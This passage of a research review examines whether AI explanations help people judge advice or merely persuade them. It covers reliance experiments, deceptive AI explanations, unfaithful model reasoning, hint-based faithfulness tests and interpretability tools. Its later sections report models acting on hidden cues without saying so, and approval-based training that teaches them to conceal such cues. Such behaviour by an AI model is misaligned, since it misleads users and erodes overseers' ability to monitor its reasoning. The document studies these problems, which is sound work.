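People dislike this sort of advertising when they discover it. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study of chatbots with advertisements inserted into their answers, 26 participants raised concerns about manipulation, and some felt tricked once they noticed the disclosure. According to *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for placing such advertisements, an advertisement inside an answer may read smoothly without a label but seem intrusive with one. That gives companies a commercial reason to keep the label inconspicuous.

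### A study that could settle the question

There is good evidence that explanations can change what people choose without telling them much about what they will like. There is far less evidence that people regret those choices. Bilgic and Mooney found that explanations could oversell books, but their participants read online reviews instead of the books themselves. Participants in Sharma and Cosley's music study and Tintarev and Masthoff's film study did try the items, and neither study showed that persuasive explanations reliably made people expect to like items more than they did.

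Self-reported liking may also understate the harm. Sharma and Cosley cite earlier work in which people changed their own ratings of films when they saw the system's predicted rating. If an explanation can raise the later rating in the same way, the gap between the two ratings will look smaller than it should. A delay of several days probably reduces this problem, but it's a short time for judging most purchases.

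The results may not carry over to expensive decisions either. A saver who picks the wrong plan could lose three years' interest, not just an evening spent on a dull film. Tintarev and Masthoff found in earlier work that people mind overselling more when the product costs more. But buyers may be more careful with expensive products, which would make them harder to persuade.

A better study would use a real shop and customers spending their own money. Researchers would recommend both suitable and unsuitable products, and randomly assign customers to receive no explanation, a balanced description, a persuasive one, or a persuasive one with a clear label. Before buying, customers would predict how much they would like the product. Months later, the researchers would ask how much they liked it, without showing them the explanation again, and check whether they had used it, returned it or bought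 from the shop again.

The researchers would also need to give some customers a product they had turned down. Sales and returns can show that an explanation oversold a product, but people can't return what they never bought. If persuasive explanations mainly drew customers away from products they would have liked better, the researchers would learn this only from customers' reactions to the products they had rejected.

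## Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Researchers can identify wrong advice when a task has a right answer, such as whether a student passed a course or which exit leads out of a maze. They can then measure discernment as well as reliance, which is difficult for tasks like picking a novel, where it is hard to prove that a choice was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, uses a definition of "appropriate reliance" that requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

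### Neutral and persuasive wording

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Laura Marusich and colleagues tested whether the tone of an explanation matters. They asked 320 people to make 20 decisions each. Half used a table of facts about a person to judge whether that person earned more than a certain income, and the other half judged whether a secondary-school student had passed a course. In every case they saw a prediction by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70 per cent of the time.

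For each task, one group saw only the prediction. The other three groups also saw the model's explanation, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

The researchers preregistered their hypotheses that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the four groups (p = 0.44, so differences this large would be common even if explanations had no effect). People did follow the AI more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase for mildly persuasive explanations was not statistically significant. Extremely persuasive explanations, some of which used exaggerated or manipulative language, slowed people's decisions but did not raise reliance further,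 perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

In an exploratory analysis they had not registered, the researchers compared how often people followed right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they had some ability to tell the difference. In the groups with explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. About 30 per cent of participants who saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23 per cent in the two groups given persuasive explanations, though that difference could be due to chance.

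The evidence that explanations reduced discernment is weaker than the evidence that they increased reliance, because each participant saw only about six wrong predictions. The unchanged accuracy doesn't settle whether discernment fell. If an AI is right 70 per cent of the time and explanations raise reliance on both right and wrong predictions by five percentage points, accuracy improves by only two points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5). An experiment with 80 people for each kind of explanation could easily miss a gain that small.

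Designers cannot separate explanation from persuasion just by telling a model to write soberly, because the result for neutral explanations shows that a plainly worded reason can be enough to win agreement. Herman's proposal still stands, since it concerns whether an explanation is faithful rather than its tone. Marusich and colleagues did not test whether the model's stated reasons had produced its predictions, so their neutral explanations may not have described the system accurately.

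### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Other experiments have found that explanations make people agree with AI advice more often without making them much better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied advice from an AI that combines several kinds of data. With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6 per cent of the time, up from 69.9 per cent, and overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time, down from 40.0 per cent. The drop could easily be due to chance. People made better decisions overall, which the paper counts as an increase in appropriate reliance. But it warns that this is not evidence of better discernment, because the effect of explanations did not reliably differ between right and wrong advice.

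In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. Written explanations most easily swayed participants with no experience of AI. These participants switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3 per cent) as when they had chosen wrongly and the AI was right (76.7 per cent). Bar-chart explanations misled experienced users most, at 59.0 per cent.

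Explanations do not always have this effect. *From Text to Trust* (2025) added analyses by a language model to an AI's recommendations and found no significant change in accuracy or reliance, whether people saw the analyses one at a time or all together. The nurse-scheduling experts also accepted about as much advice with explanations as without.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared explanations with sources that people could consult. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. The table shows how often people answered correctly when the language model was wrong.

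| What accompanied the model's wrong answer | People who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Sources only | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% |
| Neither | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% |

People spent more time on the task when they had sources, especially when the model was wrong, so they were probably using the sources to check its answers. Adding an explanation seems to have cancelled most of the benefit of the sources. But even with sources alone, more than two thirds of people got the answer wrong when the model did.

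### Explanations that defend falsehoods

In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the explanations were for predictions the model had actually made. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how people respond to AI-generated arguments for false conclusions. They had 589 people rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict on the headline and could revise their answer. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it written by GPT-3, an older model. Some verdicts were honest and others deceptive.

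A deceptive verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The explanation therefore added considerably to the harm, though most of it came from the verdict itself.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The deceptive explanations may not have been better arguments, since someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. The researchers also did not preregister this comparison. The comparison with bare verdicts is stronger evidence, because the verdict pushed people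 in the same direction with or without an explanation.

Participants found deceptive explanations of false headlines 0.35 points less convincing when the stated reason did not logically support the verdict. For true headlines, faulty logic made no reliable difference. A careful reader can notice faulty logic without knowing anything about the subject, but checking the logic does not expose a valid argument that rests on false premises. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely than others to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they overestimated their ability to judge it.

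A newer experiment shows that people's ability to reject wrong advice depends heavily on whether they have anything besides the explanation to judge it by. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people an AI's answers to 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based that trust on. They cited the explanation in about 65 per cent of cases, and this share was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

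| Average trust, 1 to 7 | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Trust based on the person's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 |

The figures in the first row are nearly equal partly because of which participants it includes. Participants who recognise an answer as wrong will probably say they are relying on their own knowledge, which puts them in the second row. The first row is therefore likely to contain many people who could not judge the answer themselves. The explanation did almost nothing to help them tell right answers from wrong ones, much like the rewritten explanations from the assistant that was right 70 per cent of the time.

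Among the wrong explanations, people most trusted those that resembled expert communication. A user who watches only for salesmanship would miss them. Similarly, in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, neutral explanations swayed people, but extreme ones swayed them no further.

Participants trusted right answers more than wrong ones, by 0.37 points on average, so they could tell the two apart to some degree. Fan and colleagues had removed the explanations that a language model rated least trustworthy, so ordinary wrong explanations may be easier to spot. They measured how much people said they trusted the answers, not what people decided.

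### Trust is a poor measure of discernment

People can give higher ratings to explanations that help them less. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. An AI recommended an answer and explained it either by showing photographs of four plates it classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

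Most participants preferred the lists and trusted the AI more when it provided them. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63 per cent of the time with the photographs and 48 per cent with the lists. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either.

This experiment also provides some evidence that explanations help in general. People who saw either kind of explanation answered 74 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 68 per cent for those who saw only the AI's recommendation. The photographs may have helped because people could compare them with the plate in front of them. If the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, people could see that the photographs of fries didn't match the plate.

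*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model's step-by-step reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who agreed and trusted more also detected fewer errors. This is another reason to be wary of trust ratings, since high trust may mean that people have stopped looking for mistakes.

### When checking is cheaper than trusting

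By 2022, several experiments had found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Some researchers thought the cause was a fixed feature of how people think. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argued instead that people choose whether to check advice, and often don't because checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task.

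Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. In some conditions it also drew its path on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, drawing the path did not reliably change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In large mazes, which are tedious to solve, it reduced overreliance. When the AI instead wrote its path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. The list contained the same route as the drawing, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves.

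In an exploratory study, the researchers made errors even more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. In another study, people relied less on wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

A simple version of this reasoning is that a person will check advice when

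p × d × L > c

Here p is her estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is what she would lose by following wrong advice, and c is the time and effort of checking, valued in euros. Suppose the saver thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that plan A is wrong for her, that the wrong plan would cost her €250, and that a check would catch half of all errors. Checking is then worth €25 to her (0.2 × 0.5 × 250). She won't check if it takes €40 worth of effort, but she will if the assistant shows its calculations and so reduces the effort to €10 worth.

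An explanation can also discourage checking by making the advice sound right. If the assistant's explanation convinces her that the chance of error is only 4 per cent, checking is worth €5 to her, and she will skip it even at the lower cost. The same explanation might both lay out the sums and reassure her that they are right. This could be why explanations help in some experiments and not in others. A line drawn through a maze makes errors easier to find and contains no reassuring prose, whereas a fluent paragraph may reassure people without giving them anything to check.

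In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, checking could achieve little because thinking about a student's age, health and study time cannot prove that the student passed. A sensible explanation can exist for a wrong prediction as well as for a right one, so d is close to zero. The maze is at the other extreme, because a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is correct.

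Fan and colleagues' results fit this pattern. In mathematics and logic, where readers can check some of the reasoning on the page, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.95 against 4.98). In biology, medicine and health, where explanations usually depend on facts that readers would have to look up, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones (5.10 against 4.76). The subjects differ in other ways too, so this support is only indirect.

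More recent work with language models also suggests that checkable explanations do better. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an AI helped people judge factual claims. Its explanations identified relevant parts of the evidence and showed how they contributed to the verdict or to the AI's uncertainty. People who saw these explanations relied on wrong advice no more than people who saw none. Earlier fact-checking studies had found that high-level summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. Pointing to the evidence seems to have removed that harm, but this doesn't show that it helped people tell right advice from wrong. The paper also warns that an AI could persuade people very effectively by quoting evidence selectively or out of context.

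In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) changed only the layout of a model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Participants' error detection rate was 73.5 per cent with ordinary text and between 80.6 and 85.6 per cent with three layouts that made the steps easier to follow. They were also faster with those layouts. But participants knew they were supposed to look for mistakes, and nine in ten of the solutions in the researchers' collection contained one. People who ask for advice in ordinary life have less reason to be suspicious, so they may not check it even when the layout makes checking easier.

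The effort of checking also depends on who is reading. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that a layperson may find a medical explanation convincing because of its technical terms, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. They propose that people should treat a language model's explanations of its own output as arguments to evaluate, which is similar to the third position. This works for the doctor, who can test the argument about blasts and panagglutinin against a blood count. A patient would have to learn some haematology before she could do the same, and until then the argument could only affect how reassured she felt.

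This limits how far Vasconcelos and colleagues' result applies. They showed that people can use explanations to reject wrong advice, which refutes the view that overreliance is inevitable. But they designed the AI's explanations so that every error was visible. A real system may justify a wrong recommendation with an explanation that contains no visible error, especially if it leaves out a relevant fact, as the case for plan A left out the commission.

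### Testing for discernment

Many studies report only overall accuracy or trust, and neither shows whether an explanation helps people tell right from wrong. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure that does. They first ask readers to judge a model's answer without seeing its reasoning. This sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the reader judged it correctly. Readers then judge the answers with the reasoning in view, and the score is the average share of correct judgements across the four groups:

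v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

The score gives equal weight to the model's right answers as a group and its wrong answers as a group, so readers cannot score well by agreeing with everything. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a reader who accepts every answer will be correct in 90 per cent of cases. But she will judge all of the right answers correctly and none of the wrong ones, so her score will be 0.5, no better than guessing.

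Zhu and colleagues mostly used language models as readers, after comparing the models' judgements with those of 19 students on 40 mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6 per cent of answers correctly without the model's reasoning and 80.9 per cent with it. They were already good at these problems, so the reasoning added little.

Across the larger tests, more accurate models tended to score lower on this measure, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognise. Training a model on people's preferences can also lower its score. For one small model, readers who had been fooled by a wrong answer alone recognised the error 71.7 per cent of the time after seeing reasoning from an earlier stage of training, but 60.2 per cent of the time after seeing reasoning from the preference-trained version. As models improve, they may therefore give fewer wrong answers, but those answers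 may be harder to recognise.

Adding information to the model's reasoning helped readers, but rewriting it in a different style or wording it to match the model's confidence did not. For mathematics, the researchers compared the reasoning with the model's other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added the results of an outside fact-check. These findings agree with the experiments on people, in which sources and visible errors helped more than a neutral tone.

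Varying persuasiveness and ease of checking separately would settle the dispute, but none of these experiments does so. Researchers could give people the same advice with no explanation, a faithful account of the system, an argument they can check, or an equally fluent argument they can't check. Each explanation would come in a neutral and a persuasive version. The errors should be the system's own, since planted errors may be unusually easy or hard to find. Participants should have money at stake and should not be told to look for mistakes.

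The experiment would need plenty of wrong advice, because a handful of errors per person gives only a rough estimate of discernment. It should also record whether people open the sources or redo the sums. If the effort of checking explains the results so far, a checkable explanation should improve discernment only among people who check it. Researchers could then test how persuasive wording affects that benefit. Designers could combine explanation and persuasion with little harm to users' judgement if people still check and catch the errors. But if the persuasive version stops people from checking, that would be a strong reason to keep the two apart, even when every claim in the explanation is true.

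## Whether an AI's stated reasons are its real ones

Designers can separate an explanation of how a system reached a recommendation from an argument for it only if someone can produce a true explanation. That is easy for the savings program, which adds up three scores that its owner can print. But many assistants are language models, and when a user asks one why it recommended plan A, the model writes the answer itself. If that answer isn't reliably connected to what led to the recommendation, it is at best an argument for plan A, even if it appears under the heading "How we chose".

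### How a model writes its explanation

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a language model's explanation of its answer cannot reflect the training data, parameters or internal activity that produced the answer, because the model has no access to them. The model writes an answer by predicting one piece of text after another. When the user asks for an explanation, it does the same again, with the question and its first answer as part of the input. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but the model still writes the explanation by predicting text.

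Sarkar calls a language model's stated reasons "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. Methods such as LIME and SHAP, by contrast, use a model's behaviour to work out which inputs mattered to an output. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that the case was real and appeared in legal databases. ChatGPT produced that reply by the same kind of prediction that had produced the case, so the reply could not confirm that the case existed.

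A language model may have some information about how its answer arose, because its calculations for each new word draw on internal states it computed for earlier words, including those of the answer. The claim that a model cannot describe its own workings is therefore too strong. Sarkar's argument does show that nothing in the ordinary process of generating text makes the model use that information, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

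Herrewijnen and colleagues add that asking for an explanation can change the decision. A model that has to justify its choice of savings plan may choose a different plan than it would have without explaining. They conclude that language models' explanations are highly plausible but "questionably faithful", and that the plausibility can hide the lack of faithfulness. The explanations are plausible partly because models tend to agree with their users, who then read reasons that fit what they already believed.

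### Does a model have reasons?

Some philosophers doubt that the model has any reasons that it could report. A reason explanation gives the considerations that the person making a decision saw as counting in its favour. "She chose plan B because she might need the money early" is a reason explanation, while "she chose plan B because she was tired and it was at the top of the page" gives only causes.

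Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* against the view, defended by Zerilli and by Baum and colleagues, that explainable AI methods show a model's own reasons for its outputs. Graff tests the view against two families of theories about reasons. In the first, a person's reasons are states that cause her action or dispose her to it, and they include the attitude that something counts in favour of acting. Graff finds it unclear how an opaque model's internal states could amount to such an attitude. For example, the savings program gives plan A 40 points for interest, but those points are not an opinion that interest is worth having.

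In the second family, a reason explanation interprets a decision so that it makes sense from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation should be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why the decision-maker thought interest was more important than access. The decision-maker must also have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff argues that opaque models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions, and that talking about a model's reasons may lead users to rely on it too much.

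The main counterargument is that people are opaque too. We usually accept a person's reasons without a full causal history of the decision, so some researchers think we should accept a machine's reasons on the same terms. Psychology gives this argument some support. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a 2005 experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and were then asked why. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking. Many people did not notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

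But people do not entirely invent the reasons they report. A later study found that misleading feedback influenced people most when their own evidence for the decision was weak. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* also rejects the claim that people and AI are equally opaque, on the grounds that AI lacks "regulative" reasons, which are roughly reasons that a person tries to live up to after giving them. For example, an adviser who tells a client that she always puts access to money first has some motive to do so with the next client.

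Graff's argument is a weaker objection to separation than it first appears. An account of the system has to state causes, but it can do so without attributing any reasons to the program, as in "the commission added five points to plan A's score". The argument is a stronger objection to an assistant that writes "I chose plan A because I care about your future", which sounds like an account of the system but is closer to the sales pitch.

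### Planted cues

Researchers cannot simply look up what caused a model's answer, so in early tests of faithfulness they introduced a cause themselves. They added a hint to the prompt that pointed to a particular answer, then compared the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changed the answer but the explanation didn't mention it, the explanation had left out a cause of the answer.

Šekrst and Geld cite two studies, by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in which models acted on hints that their written reasoning never mentioned. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted errors into it. The answer often stayed the same, which suggests that it had not depended on the steps they removed or altered.

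These tests are becoming less useful because hints seldom change newer models' answers. When a hint has no effect, the model is right not to mention it, and the researchers learn nothing about its explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the "vanishing signal problem". It quotes Anthropic's admission, in the documentation for its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning was faithful.

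The tests also have a technical weakness in that a single changed answer does not prove the hint was responsible. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may give different answers to the same prompt, and that removing a comma can change its answer.

### Can an explanation predict the next answer?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses a newer test that needs no trick. It checks whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. The researchers drew questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. In most of the datasets, the similar question came from a real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Five language models served as observers.

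The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

NSG is the normalised simulatability gain, and A is the share of predictions that are right, with or without the explanation. If observers are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them (invented figures), the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. A score of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they misled the observers.

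The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. Every model's explanations helped observers, correcting between 11 and 37 per cent of their mistakes. This is good evidence that what models write about their decisions has some value as an account of the system.

The score varied widely by subject. It was 42.8 per cent for predicting diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma, going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men would die in both cases. The stated principle cannot explain both choices.

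Explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest models and between 6 and 9 per cent for the leading ones. Only part of this comes from chance variation in the models' answers, which no explanation could predict. The researchers estimated that perfect knowledge of the most likely answers would have given Qwen3-32B a score of 77.8 per cent, but it scored 35.6 per cent.

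The researchers also replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Score with the model's own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did better in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be due to chance. The researchers take this as evidence that models know some things about themselves that outsiders don't, which counts against Sarkar's strict claim. But in the same table, an outsider's explanation provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Observers seem to have learned mostly from a sensible guess about why anyone would give that answer. Such a guess is useful when a model decides for ordinary reasons,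 but it would miss a commission mentioned only in the model's instructions.

These tasks gave the models no obvious motive to misreport, and the researchers leave open how the results would carry over to cases where a model has one. Newer models may also put less of their thinking into words. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written accounts that were fairly informative for earlier models may therefore be less informative for newer ones.

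### How training on approval affects stated reasons

Developers commonly train models on human approval, which can reward a convincing reason over a true one. Suppose an assistant drafts two replies that both recommend plan A. One mentions the commission on the plan, and the other mentions only its interest rate. A rater prefers the second because a recommendation based on a commission looks bad. Training then makes replies like the second more likely. The rater saw only the text and could not tell whether the commission had influenced the recommendation, so the model can stop mentioning the commission while still being influenced by it.

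*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) measured this with a small Llama model and two reward models, which stand in for human raters. In the first task, the model answered mathematics problems. Its prompt included a "math book" containing the solution and an instruction not to use it. The study compared taking a single response with generating 16 and keeping the one a reward model scored highest.

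Accuracy rose from 75.2 per cent with one response to 93.6 per cent when the reward model chose the best of 16, while the share of responses that disclosed using the solution fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. Accuracy also rose when the researchers replaced the solution with an irrelevant one. Having the real solution raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points with one response and by 15.0 with the best of 16, so the overall gain came mostly from the reward model choosing better mathematics rather than from more concealed cheating.

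The second task gives stronger evidence. The model had to choose "his" or "her" in sentences about people with various jobs, and was told not to rely on stereotypes. Naming the job instead of writing "person" raised the share of stereotypical answers by 7.6 percentage points when the model gave one response, and by 20.9 points when the best of 16 responses was used. Although this effect nearly tripled, the share of responses that acknowledged the job's influence rose by less than a third, from 23.3 to 30.3 per cent.

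Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model on the reward models' preferences. In seven of eight comparisons, the model came to rely more on the cue, while its acknowledgements of doing so grew more slowly or fell. The experiment used no human raters, and the instruction not to use the cue gave the model an incentive to hide that it had. An assistant has the same incentive when its owner wants it to favour a product and its users would object if they knew.

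Rewarding a model only for correct final answers puts no direct pressure on its explanation, but it doesn't make the explanation faithful. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes work in which such training improved faithfulness at first and then stopped helping. The survey also cites *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) as evidence that rewarding a model's whole written reasoning favours unfaithful responses.

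A more direct remedy is to let the training process see what the rater could not. Ferreira and colleagues told the reward model whether the answer changed when they removed the cue, and the model then gave fewer misleading explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) builds the reward on the same comparison. Let I be 1 if adding a piece of information changes the model's decision and 0 if it doesn't, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions that information and 0 if it doesn't. The training rewards the model for making M match I. Over many cases, the measure of success is the correlation

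Corr(I, M)

Suppose a commission changes an assistant's recommendation in 40 of 100 cases, and the assistant mentions the commission in 30 of those 40 and in 15 of the other 60 (invented figures). The correlation between the commission changing the recommendation and the assistant mentioning it is about 0.49. If the assistant mentioned the commission every time, it would be disclosing a fact about its owner that is worth disclosing, but users could not tell from its explanations when the commission had changed the recommendation.

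Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a separate tool to estimate which words in the input mattered most, then trained models on one-word explanations made from those words. Faithfulness improved in all three tasks and all three styles of explanation they tried, and the improvement showed signs of carrying over to longer explanations and new tasks. However, a model trained on the tool's estimates will also learn the tool's mistakes.

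These results are a reason to train explanation and persuasion separately, even if users later see both on one screen. If a developer rewards a single text for being both a true account of the model's reasons and a persuasive argument, persuasiveness will be much easier to score. The results also pose a problem for people who want to combine explanation and persuasion openly, because a model trained on such a combined reward may no longer disclose what its designers meant it to be open about.

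### Getting the account from inside the model

Researchers can also study how a model reached an answer without relying on what it writes about itself. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal feature associated with Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment could have counted against the claim that the model reached its answer by way of Texas, but the result supported it. This kind of work takes too much human effort per prompt to use for everyday recommendations.

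A faster method turns a model's internal activity into text automatically. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with an activation, the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one point in its computation. One language model describes the activation in words, and a second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for keeping the recovered numbers close to the originals. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the second step is needed because nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate.

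Researchers have used the tool to find causes the model did not report. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English. The tool's descriptions suggested the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, with prompts translated into English but responses left in other languages. In another test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of the model's plan for a rhyme and used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's internal state. The rhyme changed to match about half the time.

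Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough to recover an activation without being true. Their example is a description of a state as responding to words like "sorry" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The second model may be able to recover the activation from the first half alone, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this with an experiment. The researchers taught one of these tools to write false descriptions, then trained it on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recovered 68 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70 per cent for a tool trained in the normal way, yet 99.3 per cent of its claims about the text were implausible. Only 7.6 per cent of the normal tool's claims were plausible. Anthropic's tool for Opus 4.6 did much better, at 64 per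 cent for claims about the general theme and 24 per cent for claims about details. This is why Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and confirms them by other means.

So the tool has a weakness like the one that approval training creates, since in both cases training can reward a false description. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reduces invented content by reconstructing the source text from the activation, then having a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best earlier method. But knowing what text a model was processing leaves much unexplained about why it recommended plan A.

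Lindsey writes that as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects their internal activity directly. But the descriptions these tools produce are often wrong in their details, so the tools support separation more as a way to audit assistants than as a source of text to print beneath each recommendation. An auditor could use them to look for signs that an assistant was weighing a commission it never mentioned, then test the suspicion by changing the commission.

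### Judging the case on its merits

A good case for a recommendation doesn't need to describe how the system reached it. The saver can check that plan A earns about €258 more than plan B over three years, and the sum is right whether the assistant calculated it before recommending plan A or only afterwards, to justify the choice. Sarkar gives the example of an AI that writes spreadsheet formulas. The user needs to know what the formula does and whether it is correct, and an explanation of how the language model produced it would probably confuse her.

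Sarkar therefore wants to keep exoplanations but change their label. Under this proposal, a model asked to explain itself should say that it can't explain its own behaviour, then give arguments for and against its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues also want people to treat these texts as arguments, but insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Whether they are right depends on how the user uses the explanation. If she checks the sums and chooses plan A, she has relied on the sums. If she reads "because it pays 4 per cent" and concludes that the assistant would recommend plan A regardless of commission, she has relied on a false account, because without the commission it would recommend plan B.

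When the user can test the premises, this favours the third position, in which she treats the recommendation as an argument. That approach helps much less when she can't test them, as in many medical decisions. She then has to depend on the source, and needs to know about its record and interests.

A provider can report much about its system without querying the model. It knows who pays it, what instructions it gave the model and which documents the model received. Sarkar counts citations that users can follow as real explanations, because they rest on something other than the model's own statements. Such records don't show what difference each item made, but the provider can often find out by running the same request many times with and without it. If the assistant recommends plan A in 80 runs out of 100 when its instructions mention the commission, and in 35 when they don't, the provider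 can give the saver a true and fairly short account, whatever the model writes about its reasons.

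## When persuading by explanation becomes manipulation, and which rules draw the line

A provider can run the same request many times, learn that a commission decides what its assistant recommends to savers, and still tell them only about interest rates. Most people would call that dishonest, but whether it is also manipulation depends on the definition. Researchers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden and how to tell it from legitimate influence.

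### Three definitions of manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion, by contrast, is open about its aim.

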